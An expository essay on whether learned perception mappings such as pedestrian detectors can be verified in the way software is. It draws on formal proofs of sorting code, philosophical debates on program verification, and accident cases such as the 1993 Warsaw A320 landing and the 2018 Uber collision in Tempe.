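# Whether a machine-learned mapping from reality to information can be verified as software is

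## What it means to verify a program and what a learned mapping is

Software verification means showing that a program does what its written specification requires. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Makers of aircraft, railway signals and cars now check their safety-critical code with some mixture of proof, inspection and testing before anyone relies on it.

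Over the last decade or so, a different kind of component has entered the same machines. Engineers fit it to examples rather than writing out the rule it follows, and it turns camera images, radar returns or text into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "tumour present". People disagree about whether such a component can be verified in the same sense as a program, and a fair part of the disagreement comes from using "verified" and "correct" to mean several different things.

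### A sorting routine and a pedestrian detector

*Insertion Sort*, a chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook on machine-checked proof, defines a sorting routine as correct if, for every list of numbers, the output is in ascending order and is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each as often as before. Both conditions are needed, because a routine that always returns an empty list would satisfy the first, and one that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the second. The definition doesn't specify how the routine works, so someone could write it without having seen the code.

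A pedestrian detector receives an image from a car's camera and returns a box around each person on foot. The corresponding specification, "the output has a box around every pedestrian and no others", depends on what "pedestrian" means. The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs, as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" would include them, but it still wouldn't specify which arrays of pixel values show a person.

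In practice, engineers write rather different requirements. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an open-source emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. They required its pedestrian recogniser to be 93% accurate within 80 metres and to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. These requirements are measurable, but they allow an error rate that nobody would accept in a sorting routine. They also set how often the recogniser must be right but leave someone else to decide which answers are right.

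### Specification, verification, validation

A specification states which behaviour of an artefact counts as correct, and is written independently of the artefact. Verification means showing that the artefact meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification and the artefact built to it serve their purpose in the world. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the engineer's shorthand, in which verification checks whether the team built the system correctly and validation checks whether it built the right system.

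The two main ways to verify a program are testing and proof. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The Software Foundations chapter tests its sorting routine on the first eleven digits of pi and gets them back in order, which shows that the routine works for that list. A proof covers every list by following the structure of the code. Roughly, the proof for this routine starts with the empty list, which is already in order. For a longer list, the program sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first number before the first element that is at least as large. If the rest is in order, the list is still in order after the insertion. So the routine works for lists of length one, therefore for lists of length two, and so on for every length.

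The method also works on larger programs than this toy example. In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues proved a competitive Java sorting routine of some 900 lines correct for all permitted inputs, against a top-level specification of eight lines. The proof took about four person-months, 2,500 lines of auxiliary annotation and a million proof steps, of which they did about 4,000 by hand. They had to assume that the computer would not run out of memory. While working on the proof, they found that the original version never finished on an array that repeated one value many times.

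Bugs can survive testing and long use, as they did in TimSort, Java's standard sorting routine. Tim Peters wrote the algorithm in 2002, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, phones and cloud services that run it well into the billions. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) describes how an attempt to prove the Java version correct turned up inputs that crash it. Java's first repair was also inadequate. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) presents an input that needs 50 places on an internal stack where the code allowed 49. Ordinary use was unlikely ever to produce that input.

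A verified program still needs validation, because a proof shows only that the program meets the specification somebody wrote. An older edition of the textbook chapter, Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, has a section on making sure that the specification is right. If its specification had left out the word "permutation", a routine that always returns an empty list would have passed. The current edition has students define "sorted" in more than one way and prove the definitions equivalent. This guards against mistakes in the wording of a definition, but only the user can say whether they wanted ascending order.

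The machine-learning literature often uses "verification" more loosely. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, define it as providing auditable evidence, from tests or mathematical proofs, that a model will still satisfy its requirements on inputs absent from its training data. Engineers routinely verify learned models in this sense. It is harder to establish whether such evidence can ever show that a model meets a specification, as a proof can for a sorting routine.

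### How training fixes a function

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. Albarghouthi's minimal example takes a number x and returns max(0, 2x + 1). It doubles x, adds one, and replaces a negative result with zero. The 2 and the 1 are the network's weights (the added constant is strictly a "bias", but we call both weights here). An image recogniser chains many such steps and may have millions of weights.

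People choose the arrangement of steps, and training sets the weights. The engineers assemble a training set of inputs, each paired with a label, which is someone's record of the correct answer. For a pedestrian detector, an annotator draws a box around every pedestrian in every image. A training program starts from more or less arbitrary weights, computes the network's outputs, measures how far they are from the labels, and slightly adjusts each weight to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the engineers stop and freeze the weights. They then run the network on a test set, labelled examples kept out of training, to estimate how it will do on inputs it was not fitted to. Borg and colleagues kept three separate collections: one for development, one for internal tests, and one for final verification that was not to influence training.

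A learned mapping is a function from observations to statements about the world that is produced by training on examples rather than written by hand. In *Verification of the learned model*, a companion to the guide by Ashmore and colleagues, Khlaaf and Ryan explain how this affects verification. Ordinary proof assumes that one can work out what a program does from its design and source code, but the design of a learning system specifies how it learns without determining what it will learn.

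Training can also produce a mapping that agrees with the labels but relies on the wrong feature. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, presumably because the training images of bears tended to contain snow. Labels can also be wrong, as when an annotator forgets a bounding box or puts it in the wrong place. The label is therefore distinct from the ground truth, which is the correct answer for the actual state of the world.

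### The mapping, defined

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, supply a notation that makes these distinctions exact (they needed it for Tiler, an algorithm that bounds a network's error about a simple, fully modelled scene). It has four parts:

- S is a set of states of the world, the facts that the output is meant to report. For the detector, a state includes where each person stands, the light, the weather and whatever else affects the picture.
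- g is the observation process. It takes a state s to the set g(s) of input vectors that the state can produce. An input vector is the list of numbers that the network receives, here the pixel values. g(s) is a set because noise in the sensor can turn one scene into many slightly different images.
- λ is the ground truth. It takes a state s to the correct answer λ(s).
- f is the learned function. It takes an input vector x to an answer f(x).

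Write d for the distance between two answers and ε for the tolerance. The mapping is correct about the world when

d(f(x), λ(s)) ≤ ε, for every s in S and every x in g(s).

This condition is unusual because λ takes the state as input, while f takes only the image. If g discards information that the answer depends on, f cannot recover it.

Suppose a man in dark clothes stands on an unlit road, beyond the reach of the headlights. Call this state s₁, and let s₂ be the same road without him. The camera rounds the brightness of each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255, and in both states every pixel rounds to 0, so both states can produce the same input vector x. The correct answers are "pedestrian" for s₁ and "no pedestrian" for s₂. Since f is a function, it has one output for x, and that output is wrong in one of the two states.

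The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose the task is to report the distance to the nearest figure. A person at 20 metres and a half-size cardboard copy at 10 metres give the same image. Any single answer is wrong by at least 5 metres for one of them, and the best is 15 metres. In general, if two states share an input vector and their correct answers differ by more than 2ε, no function satisfies the condition. Yang and Rinard handle this by attaching to each input vector the set of all answers that are true in some state able to produce it. They define the error at x as the distance from f(x) to the farthest member of that set.

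More training data can't fix this kind of failure, but an engineer can restrict S to daylight, improve g with a thermal camera, or accept a larger ε. The National Academies list signal ambiguity, which occurs with distant objects and in poor light, rain, fog or snow, as a source of error separate from imperfect learning. If S is as broad as "a city street", we should therefore expect the condition to fail somewhere, even before any training. A sensible claim of correctness has to specify an S and a g for which it could be true.

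### Three claims that "the model is correct" can make

First, the phrase can mean implementation correctness, which requires the code to compute exactly the function f that the trained weights define. Ordinary software tools can be used to check for this. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug finder over the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector. They found memory leaks, unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible-looking weights, and a possible conflict in which one part of the program displays a camera image while another processes it. These bugs are worth fixing, but a flawless version would still compute the function the weights define, including the snow rule.

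People also call a model correct when f has some stated property over input vectors. The best-studied property is robustness, which means that the output for a given x stays the same for every x′ that differs from x by less than a stated amount. Mathematicians can prove such properties for some networks. Yang and Rinard observe, however, that a stable output need not be correct. A function that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust and easy to implement correctly, but it is wrong whenever the image shows a pedestrian.

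A passenger or a patient cares about correctness about the world, the condition displayed above. The two other claims can support it, since a crash in the code or an output that flips when a single pixel changes is a reason to doubt the answers. But neither claim implies correctness about the world, and the argument below concerns only that.

### Systematic and random error

A random error happens by chance, as when a stray electrical disturbance flips a bit in memory, while a systematic error happens every time certain conditions are met. The Java crash was systematic because certain lists always triggered it.

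Like the Java routine, a trained model with frozen weights always yields the same f(x) for the same x. (Some language models choose their wording at random, but the probabilities they draw from are a fixed function of the input.) Training therefore fixes which input vectors f gets right and which it gets wrong. Engineers nevertheless report a detector's performance as a rate, usually the miss rate, which is the number of pedestrians missed divided by the number present. The randomness in this rate comes from who happens to walk in front of the camera, so the rate changes with the mix of people or the weather even when f stays the same.

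Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, studied the conditions under which detectors miss pedestrians. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street scenes from 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who were seen from the side, had their legs parallel or had straight elbows, and hidden lower limbs impaired detection more than a hidden head. Weakness on side views is a safety concern because a person seen from the side is typically crossing in front of the car. The best detector missed 8.14% of pedestrians at a moderate confidence threshold, and its miss rate was 8.8 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults across the detectors it covers.

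Whether a detector errs depends on the whole input vector, and "ankle hidden" only roughly describes a region of inputs where errors are common. These findings therefore do not mean that a detector misses everyone with a hidden ankle. Sensor noise also adds some real randomness, because it can move an image back and forth across the boundary of such a region.

The distinction between random and systematic faults matters most when someone multiplies error rates. Suppose a detector misses 8% of pedestrians and the car takes five images of each. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a person in all five would be 0.08⁵, about three in a million. If the detector misses a person because of her coat and the dusk, it fails on all five images together, and the chance stays near 8%. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between, and an engineer cannot tell where from the 8% figure alone.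 *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the ground truth is not available during operation, so the car cannot simply check its answers as it drives. Safety standards for ordinary software also treat its faults as systematic, so having systematic faults does not by itself set learned mappings apart.

### The argument against verification

With these terms in place, the case that nobody can verify a learned mapping has five premises:

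1. To verify an artefact is to show that it meets an independent specification.
2. Learned mappings have no complete specification.
3. Data cannot take its place.
4. Testing cannot exclude systematic error at the rates that critical uses require.
5. Proofs about a network concern input vectors, not the world.

Hence nobody can verify such mappings as they can verify software.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it has practical consequences. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed the software methods recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and found that only about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods still apply without a specification. They made the generous assumption that a person can read and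 understand the implementation.

Premise 2 has wide support. Albarghouthi thinks it unrealistic to prove full correctness for image recognition or translation, because people use deep learning precisely where they cannot define the task mathematically. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. According to *CAMUS* (2019), most uses of deep learning lack a formal definition even of the input. However, the premise describes the tasks people give to networks, and networks can also perform tasks that are well specified. Khlaaf and Ryan accept that existing tools can check a network against mathematical constraints when its task was well specified from the start, but they deny that perception is such a task.

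The sources differ more over premise 3, at least in wording. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is no adequate substitute for a specification, because it is finite and perhaps unrepresentative, while a specification can cover infinitely many cases. Agreement with the training set also proves little, since training is designed to produce it. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, by contrast, says that engineers must treat the data set as part of the specification. The National Academies go further and say that the data specify what an ML component should do, but add that this specification will always be incomplete. Both sides therefore accept that the data are incomplete as a specification, but they disagree about whether such a specification is good enough to verify against.

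Premise 4 depends on its phrase about rates. Testing on a few hundred well-chosen pedestrians would help to check a limit of 7% missed, but it would be much less useful for far rarer failures. *CAMUS* gives the usual reason, which is that the space of possible situations is enormous, perhaps infinite, and incidents are rare. Premise 5 is exactly right for robustness proofs but too strong for proofs in general, because a proof can cover the world wherever somebody can write down S, g and λ. That is feasible for a painted road and an idealised camera but looks a good deal harder for a street in November. Much of the argument depends on how much harder it is.

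Each premise rules out one way to avoid the conclusion, so the conclusion holds only where all the premises do. If engineers can specify the task in some narrow domain, or if testing suffices at the error rate some application tolerates, the argument does not apply there, even if it applies to driving on city streets.

It also depends on an unstated assumption that verifying ordinary software settles correctness about the world. That is true in the special case of the sorting routine, because the "state of the world" is the input list itself, so g loses no information and anyone can work out the correct answer from the input alone. But a proof about a program that controls a car's brakes takes the reading from a wheel-speed sensor as given, whether or not the wheel is turning at that speed. If proofs about conventional programs also take their input as given, then premise 5 counts against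 them as much as against networks, and the contrast between the two needs another basis.

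## How far conventional software is verified against the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large force of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat had reasons to doubt it: the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected from the risen moon, a possibility its designers had not foreseen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) took the story from newspaper reports of that December and asked whether a proof that the warning system was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

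He thought it would not. People had worked out by hand, without training anything, how the Thule system should turn radar echoes into warnings, so his reasons apply to conventional software.

### Program, model and world

Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox and in Stanford's philosophy department, argues that a proof of correctness shows only that a program is consistent with its specification. Programmers first form a model of the problem, which includes some objects and properties and leaves out the rest. The model for a system that administers drugs might treat absorption as proportional to the patient's weight and leave out the patient's taste in music. The programmers then write both the specification and the program in the model's terms, so the proof compares two descriptions that share a model. Smith wants to call this "relative consistency", and thinks that calling it correctness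 is "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

Whether the model fits the world is a separate question, and Smith's main claim is that nobody has a theory of it. (The branch of logic called model theory covers how descriptions relate to models.) Suppose the model behind a warning system includes missiles but leaves out the moon. The specification and the program can then agree about every possible echo, and both will be wrong when the moon rises and returns one. More careful designers might have thought of the moon, but every model leaves out nearly everything, and it is hard to know in advance which omission will matter. Smith's more everyday example is traffic lights that sense waiting cars with metal detectors under the road but miss bicycles, which contain too little iron to trigger them.

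Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that this is too general. He says that a facsimile, such as a tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel, differs from the original in some respects, whereas an abstraction, such as the number of oranges in a bowl, only leaves things out. "My jacket is red" can be exactly true even though it doesn't mention the jacket's size. Ladkin also argues that if we knew the world only through models, we could never tell whether a model fitted. Since we sometimes can tell, we must have some access to the world itself, so we could sometimes describe it directly in a specification.

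The reply works well for programs about mathematics, such as the sorting routine, but less well for others. The statement about the jacket may be exactly true, but somebody has to look at the jacket to find out, because a proof about a program can't establish it. Ladkin accepts that in cases like the missile-warning system or the drug dispenser, it may be impossible to establish precisely whether the system does what its users intend. So he and Smith disagree about verification in general, but only slightly about programs that report on the physical world.

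### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" for the more radical claim that program verification is impossible in principle. The article drew a large and often angry response, which Barwise tried to sort out the following year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*.

Fetzer distinguishes an algorithm, which is an abstract procedure, from a program that a machine can execute. Mathematicians can prove things conclusively about algorithms, but a running computer is a complicated physical cause, and people know about physical causes only through experience, which never brings certainty. So, he argues, no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs. He was arguing partly against Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced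 from its text. Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence without the phrase "in any given environment", and a reader, Richard Dudley, complained about the omission. Barwise answered that the phrase didn't settle much, because "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) replied that engineers can analyse a computer down to its logic gates, and that a physical gate behaves so nearly like its mathematical counterpart that the difference does not matter. They argued that if this difference ruled out useful conclusions, it would rule out physics as well. Dobson and Randell thought that the verifiers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had misunderstood what a proof offers. They held that a proof gives evidence that a program will run correctly, by showing that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

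Barwise answers that verification is a branch of applied mathematics. An astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without proving anything about the planet itself, because the theorem is about a model and there is separate evidence that the model fits. He thinks models of computers are more reliable than most, since people built the machines and know how they work. Fetzer is right that the proof doesn't cover the hardware, but this gives us little reason to distrust it. The objection also doesn't distinguish programs from neural networks, since both run on chips.

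Barwise distinguishes *program* correctness, which means that the machine computes the intended algorithm, from *system* correctness, which means that it does the intended job in the world. Proving system correctness would also require a reliable model of the surroundings and the users. He expects this to be so much harder that modelling the computer, or the solar system, is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He says that many of the bugs in released programs are mismatches between the assumed surroundings and the actual ones.

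### What a specification leaves to the world

Edsger Dijkstra, another pioneer of program proof, drew the boundary in a similar place but saw it as an advantage. In 1989 he separated the "correctness problem", how to design an engine that meets the specification, from the "pleasantness problem", whether an engine that meets it is the one we would like to have. The specification was a firewall between them. He assigned the first problem to symbol manipulation and the second to psychology and experiment. This is close to the division between verification and validation.

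Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, quotes this passage and argues that the firewall fails for systems that act on the physical world. We judge a radiotherapy system by whether patients receive the prescribed doses in the prescribed places, and we can't determine this by examining the software. The software and the equipment also affect each other continually. One part of a program may move something that another part senses, so parts with no connection in the code can still communicate through the world. Jackson concludes that no intelligible formal specification can cleanly separate the software's behaviour from that of its surroundings.

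Even so, it helps to write down what each side contributes. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson did this with a formula:

W, Spec ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a statement about the world that the customer wants to be true. Spec is the specification, which covers only what the machine does with the signals that reach it. W is the set of domain assumptions, which describe how the world behaves and how it is connected to those signals. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and Spec together. (Zave and Jackson write S for the specification, but S already stands for the set of states of the world.)

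Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, explain the same idea with a self-driving car. To show that the car's risk of collision is acceptably low, its makers must assume that the sensors capture the scene accurately, that the steering works, that the weather allows clear images, and that the driver will take over if a sensor fails. If any of these assumptions is false, the car may crash no matter how well they have verified the control software.

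The formula allows two proofs, one that the program meets Spec and one that W and Spec entail R. Neither proof shows that W is true. For a system with sensors, W includes the relation between the state of the world and the input, which is the observation process g.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. It ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h) and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Two people died. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the landing from the official Polish report, adding his own estimates of the aerodynamics.

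An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, with reverse thrust from its engines, and with ground spoilers, panels on the wings that rise to destroy the lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Opening the spoilers in flight would be dangerous, so the aircraft needs to establish that it is on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly. The A320's designers inferred it from two other things. If the pilot had selected the spoilers, they opened when

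- the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each, or
- the wheels on both main gears were turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots.

Reverse thrust required the first condition. The wheel brakes had a separate rule, also based on wheel speed. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left one followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers started to operate only after the left gear touched down, and the wheel brakes started about four seconds after that. In the nine seconds between the two touchdowns, the aircraft was rolling or sliding along the runway, but the system did not classify it as on the ground.

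By Leyman's figures, the struts failed to compress because the wings were still carrying too much of the aircraft's weight. The aircraft weighed about 58.8 tonnes. In a wings-level landing, compressing both struts would have taken 6.3 tonnes on each, or 12.6 in total, so the wings could carry at most 46.2. The crew had approached faster than normal because of reported wind shear. At 149 knots, roughly the speed when the nose wheel came down, Leyman estimates the lift at 49.5 tonnes, which left only 9.3 on the wheels. At 143 knots the lift would have fallen to 45.6 tonnes, leaving 13.2, just enough to compress both struts. He calculates that even a level landing would have delayed the sequence by about four seconds. The crew held one wing high against the crosswind, which made the delay longer. The spoilers were meant to remove lift, but that lift delayed their deployment by keeping weight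 off the wheels.

The second condition could have made up for the failure of the first, but the lightly loaded tyres were aquaplaning on about three millimetres of water and never reached the required speed. In the design, the aircraft had two separate ways of detecting the runway. In this landing high speed made both fail, because it produced the lift and, together with the water and worn tyres, the aquaplaning.

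In the terms of the formula, R has two parts: the spoilers should open once the aircraft has landed, and they should stay shut in flight. Spec is the rule above. To derive R from it, W must contain two assumptions:

- W₁: if the aircraft is on the runway, both struts are compressed or the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots.
- W₂: if both struts are compressed or the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots, the aircraft is on the runway.

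W₁ was false for nine seconds. Kang and Shaw describe the accident's failed assumption as the one that wheel speed implies being on the ground, which is part of W₂, but aquaplaning violates the converse, that being on the ground implies wheel speed. There is also a trade-off between W₁ and W₂, since a stricter test for being on the ground protects better against the spoilers opening in flight but makes them more likely to stay shut on a runway.

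The aircraft behaved as its designers specified. A proof that the braking software followed that rule would have been valid, but it would not have changed the landing. The error was also systematic, since the same speed, bank and water would presumably cause the same delay again. Ladkin reports one engineer's view that a "software bug" is just a system design fault located in software. On that view, this would be a software bug even though there was no coding mistake.

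Leyman is reluctant to blame the logic alone. In his model, removing only the delay would have cut the stopping distance to 2,745 metres, less than the 2,830 metres of runway he counts as available. But if the crew had kept to the airline's limits for airspeed and tailwind, both struts would have compressed in time and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres. He therefore treats the crew's decisions, the design and the weather all as causes.

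### What a proof of the program is still worth

Several specialists believe that the Warsaw accident is typical, and if it is, proofs address a small part of the problem. Leveson (2020) writes in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". She adds that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, as Smith had argued 35 years earlier. Kang and Shaw cite a National Academies study of software dependability that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the code, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems. In 1996 Hoare said that he and his colleagues had been mistaken, and that failures in large critical programs had nearly always come from inadequate analysis of requirements or inadequate management.

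The 3% figure describes accidents with software that people had mostly tested and reviewed before using it, so it may be low partly because those methods work. We can't infer from it how many accidents there would be if engineers stopped looking for bugs. It can also be hard to distinguish a bug from a bad requirement. Jackson mentions the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software defects caused massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Much of its code came from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, whose hardware had kept the same flaws from doing harm, so they became deadly only when W changed.

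A proof at least excludes a whole class of errors for every permitted input, as the Java sorting proofs did. Despite his objections, Smith grants that attempting a proof is very useful, because people have to set out their model explicitly and often find simple bugs in the process.

It also narrows down the source of a failure. Ladkin suggests writing a specification in the form "either the hardware has failed, or P", where P is what the program should do. If the program has been proved to meet this specification and P nevertheless fails, the hardware has failed, and the owner needs a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. He treats human operators similarly, specifying how the system behaves if they follow their procedures. The same reasoning extends to all of W. Given proofs that the program meets Spec and that W and Spec together entail R, a violation of R means that the hardware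 has failed or that some assumption in W is false. At Warsaw, this would have led an investigator directly to W₁.

### Whether learned mappings are any worse off

One could conclude that learned mappings are no worse off than ordinary software. Engineers put systems into service that assumed a strong echo meant a missile or that a landed aircraft's wheels would spin, though nobody had proved either assumption. A proof about a braking program stops at the strut switch, just as a proof about a network stops at the input vector. Kang and Shaw add that most conventional components are opaque in practice too, because people could in principle understand them by reading the code but generally use them without doing so.

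This seems a correct answer to premise 5 of the argument against verification, but it overlooks how conventional engineers come to trust W. They collect evidence for it, often over decades, though they don't prove it. In Jackson's example, pilots began asking around 1918 for aircraft that were "stable, responsive, unsurprising". Researchers, designers and pilots needed more than twenty years to work out which measurable properties would satisfy them, and the answers held only for the standard aircraft layout of the time. Smith likewise observes that people accept most programs because the programs have worked reliably in use for a substantial period, and that a proof is at best extra insurance.

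The opposite conclusion is that hand-written mappings are easier to verify because their assumptions are few, explicit and open to physical argument. The spoiler rule has two conditions and two thresholds. A reader can use a table of lift against speed to work out when an aircraft might be on a runway and satisfy neither condition. Leyman calculates that the logic works up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots in wind shear, which left a margin of three, while Airbus's manual allowed 15. A safety engineer could have done this calculation before 1993 and objected to the margin. Engineers could also aim a repair at a specific condition. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus later changed the logic so that the wings lose some of their lift immediately on touchdown.

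The formula also applies to a car with a learned pedestrian detector. R requires the car to brake when a person is in its path, and Spec says that the controller brakes whenever the detector outputs "pedestrian". Deriving R then requires W to include the assumption that the detector outputs "pedestrian" whenever a person is in the path. But that is half of what we wanted to establish about the detector (the other half is that it raises no false alarms). The derivation is valid, and someone could verify the controller perfectly, but all the difficulty is now in justifying that assumption.

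The argument at Warsaw depended on W₁ in a similar way, and W₁ was false. But W₁ concerns struts, wheels and a runway, and physical laws connect load, lift and speed. The assumption about the detector concerns a function defined by millions of weights. An engineer can examine each weight, but none of them stands for a coat or for dusk, so it is not obvious where a physical argument would start. Training has moved the relation between world and information from W, where people had to write it down, into the component.

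The second conclusion therefore has more merit than the first, but it is limited. Code that can be inspected may not have been, and the rule's simplicity did not prevent the accident at Warsaw. The advantage also shrinks as hand-written code grows, because the assumptions about the world in a program of several million lines may be scattered through code that no one person has read. And the comparison is slightly unfair to learning. The A320's designers could write a short rule because their question was narrow and their sensors measured something close to the answer, but nobody has a comparably short rule for recognising pedestrians in an image.

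When the right wheel first touched the runway at Warsaw, the wings were still carrying about seven-eighths of the aircraft's weight. Whether the aircraft was "on the ground" at that moment depends on what one wants to do next, and the designers had to set a numerical threshold to decide it.

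## Whether the task can be specified

The designers of the A320 defined "on the ground" by a load and a wheel speed. The definition failed at Warsaw, but they could at least write one. Under Premise 2 of the argument against verification, nobody can write such a definition for the tasks people give to learned mappings. The reasoning is that we train a model because we cannot write the function down, so we have nothing to verify the model against.

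### Specifying pixels and specifying the world

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) illustrates the problem with two functions. One computes tax deductions from a person's income and expenses, and its description refers to a part of the US tax code. A programmer can write the function from this description, and a colleague can rely on it without seeing the code. The other function takes an audio file and returns the text spoken in it. That description conveys the purpose, but a tester can't use it to decide whether a transcript is good enough.

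This difficulty leads Albarghouthi to call proofs of full correctness unrealistic for such tasks. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give the example of a car that must slow down when a stop sign appears ahead. Stating this as a condition on the input vector would require describing every possible stop sign in pixel values, at every position and angle. They call this extremely hard, and cite Seshia and Sadigh, who argued in 2016 that it is impossible. They add that anyone who could do it could program a detector directly from the specification, and so would not need machine learning.

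That last inference isn't valid for every task. One line is enough to specify the factoring of a large number n (return two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is n), yet nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers. But the inference is valid for the network in this example, because the network has only four possible outputs: left, right, accelerate and decelerate. If a computer could check any output for any image against the specification, a program could try the four outputs in turn and return one that passes. That program would be a working controller, so engineers would train a network only to save time or memory.

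All of this concerns specifications written in terms of pixels, but the ground truth λ takes a state of the world as its input. "Decelerate if there is a stop sign ahead" is a usable specification for anyone who can walk up to the sign or who put it there for a test. It doesn't yield a detector, because the car receives only the image. Premise 2 is therefore well supported if it means that nobody can write the correct answer as a function of the input vector, but often false if it means that nobody can say which answers are correct in which states of the world.

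### Statues, costumes and bicycles

Some cases that seem hard to specify have clear correct answers, even though a detector may get them wrong. A bronze statue is not a pedestrian, and a person walking in a bear costume is one.

A pedestrian's reflection in a shop window is more awkward, because the person exists but is not where the image shows them. If the specification covers only whether a pedestrian is present, "yes" is correct, but if it requires a position, a box drawn around the reflection is wrong. Whoever writes the specification can choose either version, but they might not notice that they have to choose until a detector reports a person inside the shop.

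A person pushing a bicycle is on foot, and so is a pedestrian by the dictionary definition. But if the specification has separate categories for pedestrians and cyclists, annotators need a rule for this case, or they will label it inconsistently. Either rule will do for labelling if everyone follows it, but the choice may matter more for driving, because software that expects cyclists to ride along the road could predict the wrong path for someone walking across it.

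### The collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an experimental automated car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reports that the sensors picked up the woman and her bicycle and the system interpreted them as an obstacle, but its classification changed rapidly and kept resetting during the last five seconds before the collision. The car was running without the automatic braking that Volvo had installed, and Uber's own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact.

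Conflicting labels like these can result from a gap in the specification as well as from a classifier error. Suppose the designers of such a car provide for pedestrians on crossings and cyclists riding along the road, but leave out people who walk a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. A classifier could then be right in every case the specification covers and still have no correct answer for this woman. More training on the existing categories would not help, because somebody has to notice the missing case and add it.

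The requirement on the whole car can have a similar gap. There was an obstacle in the road, whichever label was right. A rule to brake for anything solid in the car's path would not have depended on the label, though a car that follows it will also brake for some harmless things. Whatever rule Uber's system had for an obstacle whose class was unsettled did not make the car brake in time.

Safety engineers call the difference between the function they intend and the function they specify the "semantic gap". In *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, who work on the safety case for a driverless regional train, give two reasons why learned systems have this gap. The first is that training determines a large number of parameters, which no developer specifies and few people can interpret. The second is that the operational domain is so complex that researchers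 still don't know how detailed a description of it has to be. Strictly, the first reason explains a separate problem, that a system's behaviour may differ from the intention even when the specification is perfect. A missing category is a semantic gap, and it comes from the complexity of the domain. Hand-written software can have the same gap, as the early-warning station at Thule did when its designers didn't account for the moon.

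### Vagueness, disagreement and ignorance

People who say that a task has no specification may mean any of three difficulties, which have different consequences.

The concept may be vague. Someone halfway off a bicycle is not clearly a pedestrian or a cyclist, and it is not obvious whether a transcript should include every "um". People can decide which answer is correct in such cases, or they can let λ(s) be a set of acceptable answers near the boundary and count any of them as correct. This makes the specification less precise, but it does not prevent verification.

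Experts may also disagree about a case. *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, lecture slides from the Machine Learning in Production course that accompanies Kästner's book, gives human judgement and disagreement as a reason why there is often no reliable ground truth. Its example is a model that sorts patients into benign, grade 3 cancer and grade 5 cancer. If radiologists disagree about whether a patient has cancer and a later biopsy shows who was right, a ground truth existed even though they disagreed about the label. If nothing could show who was right, as when people disagree about whether a remark is rude, the specification has to state whose judgement counts.

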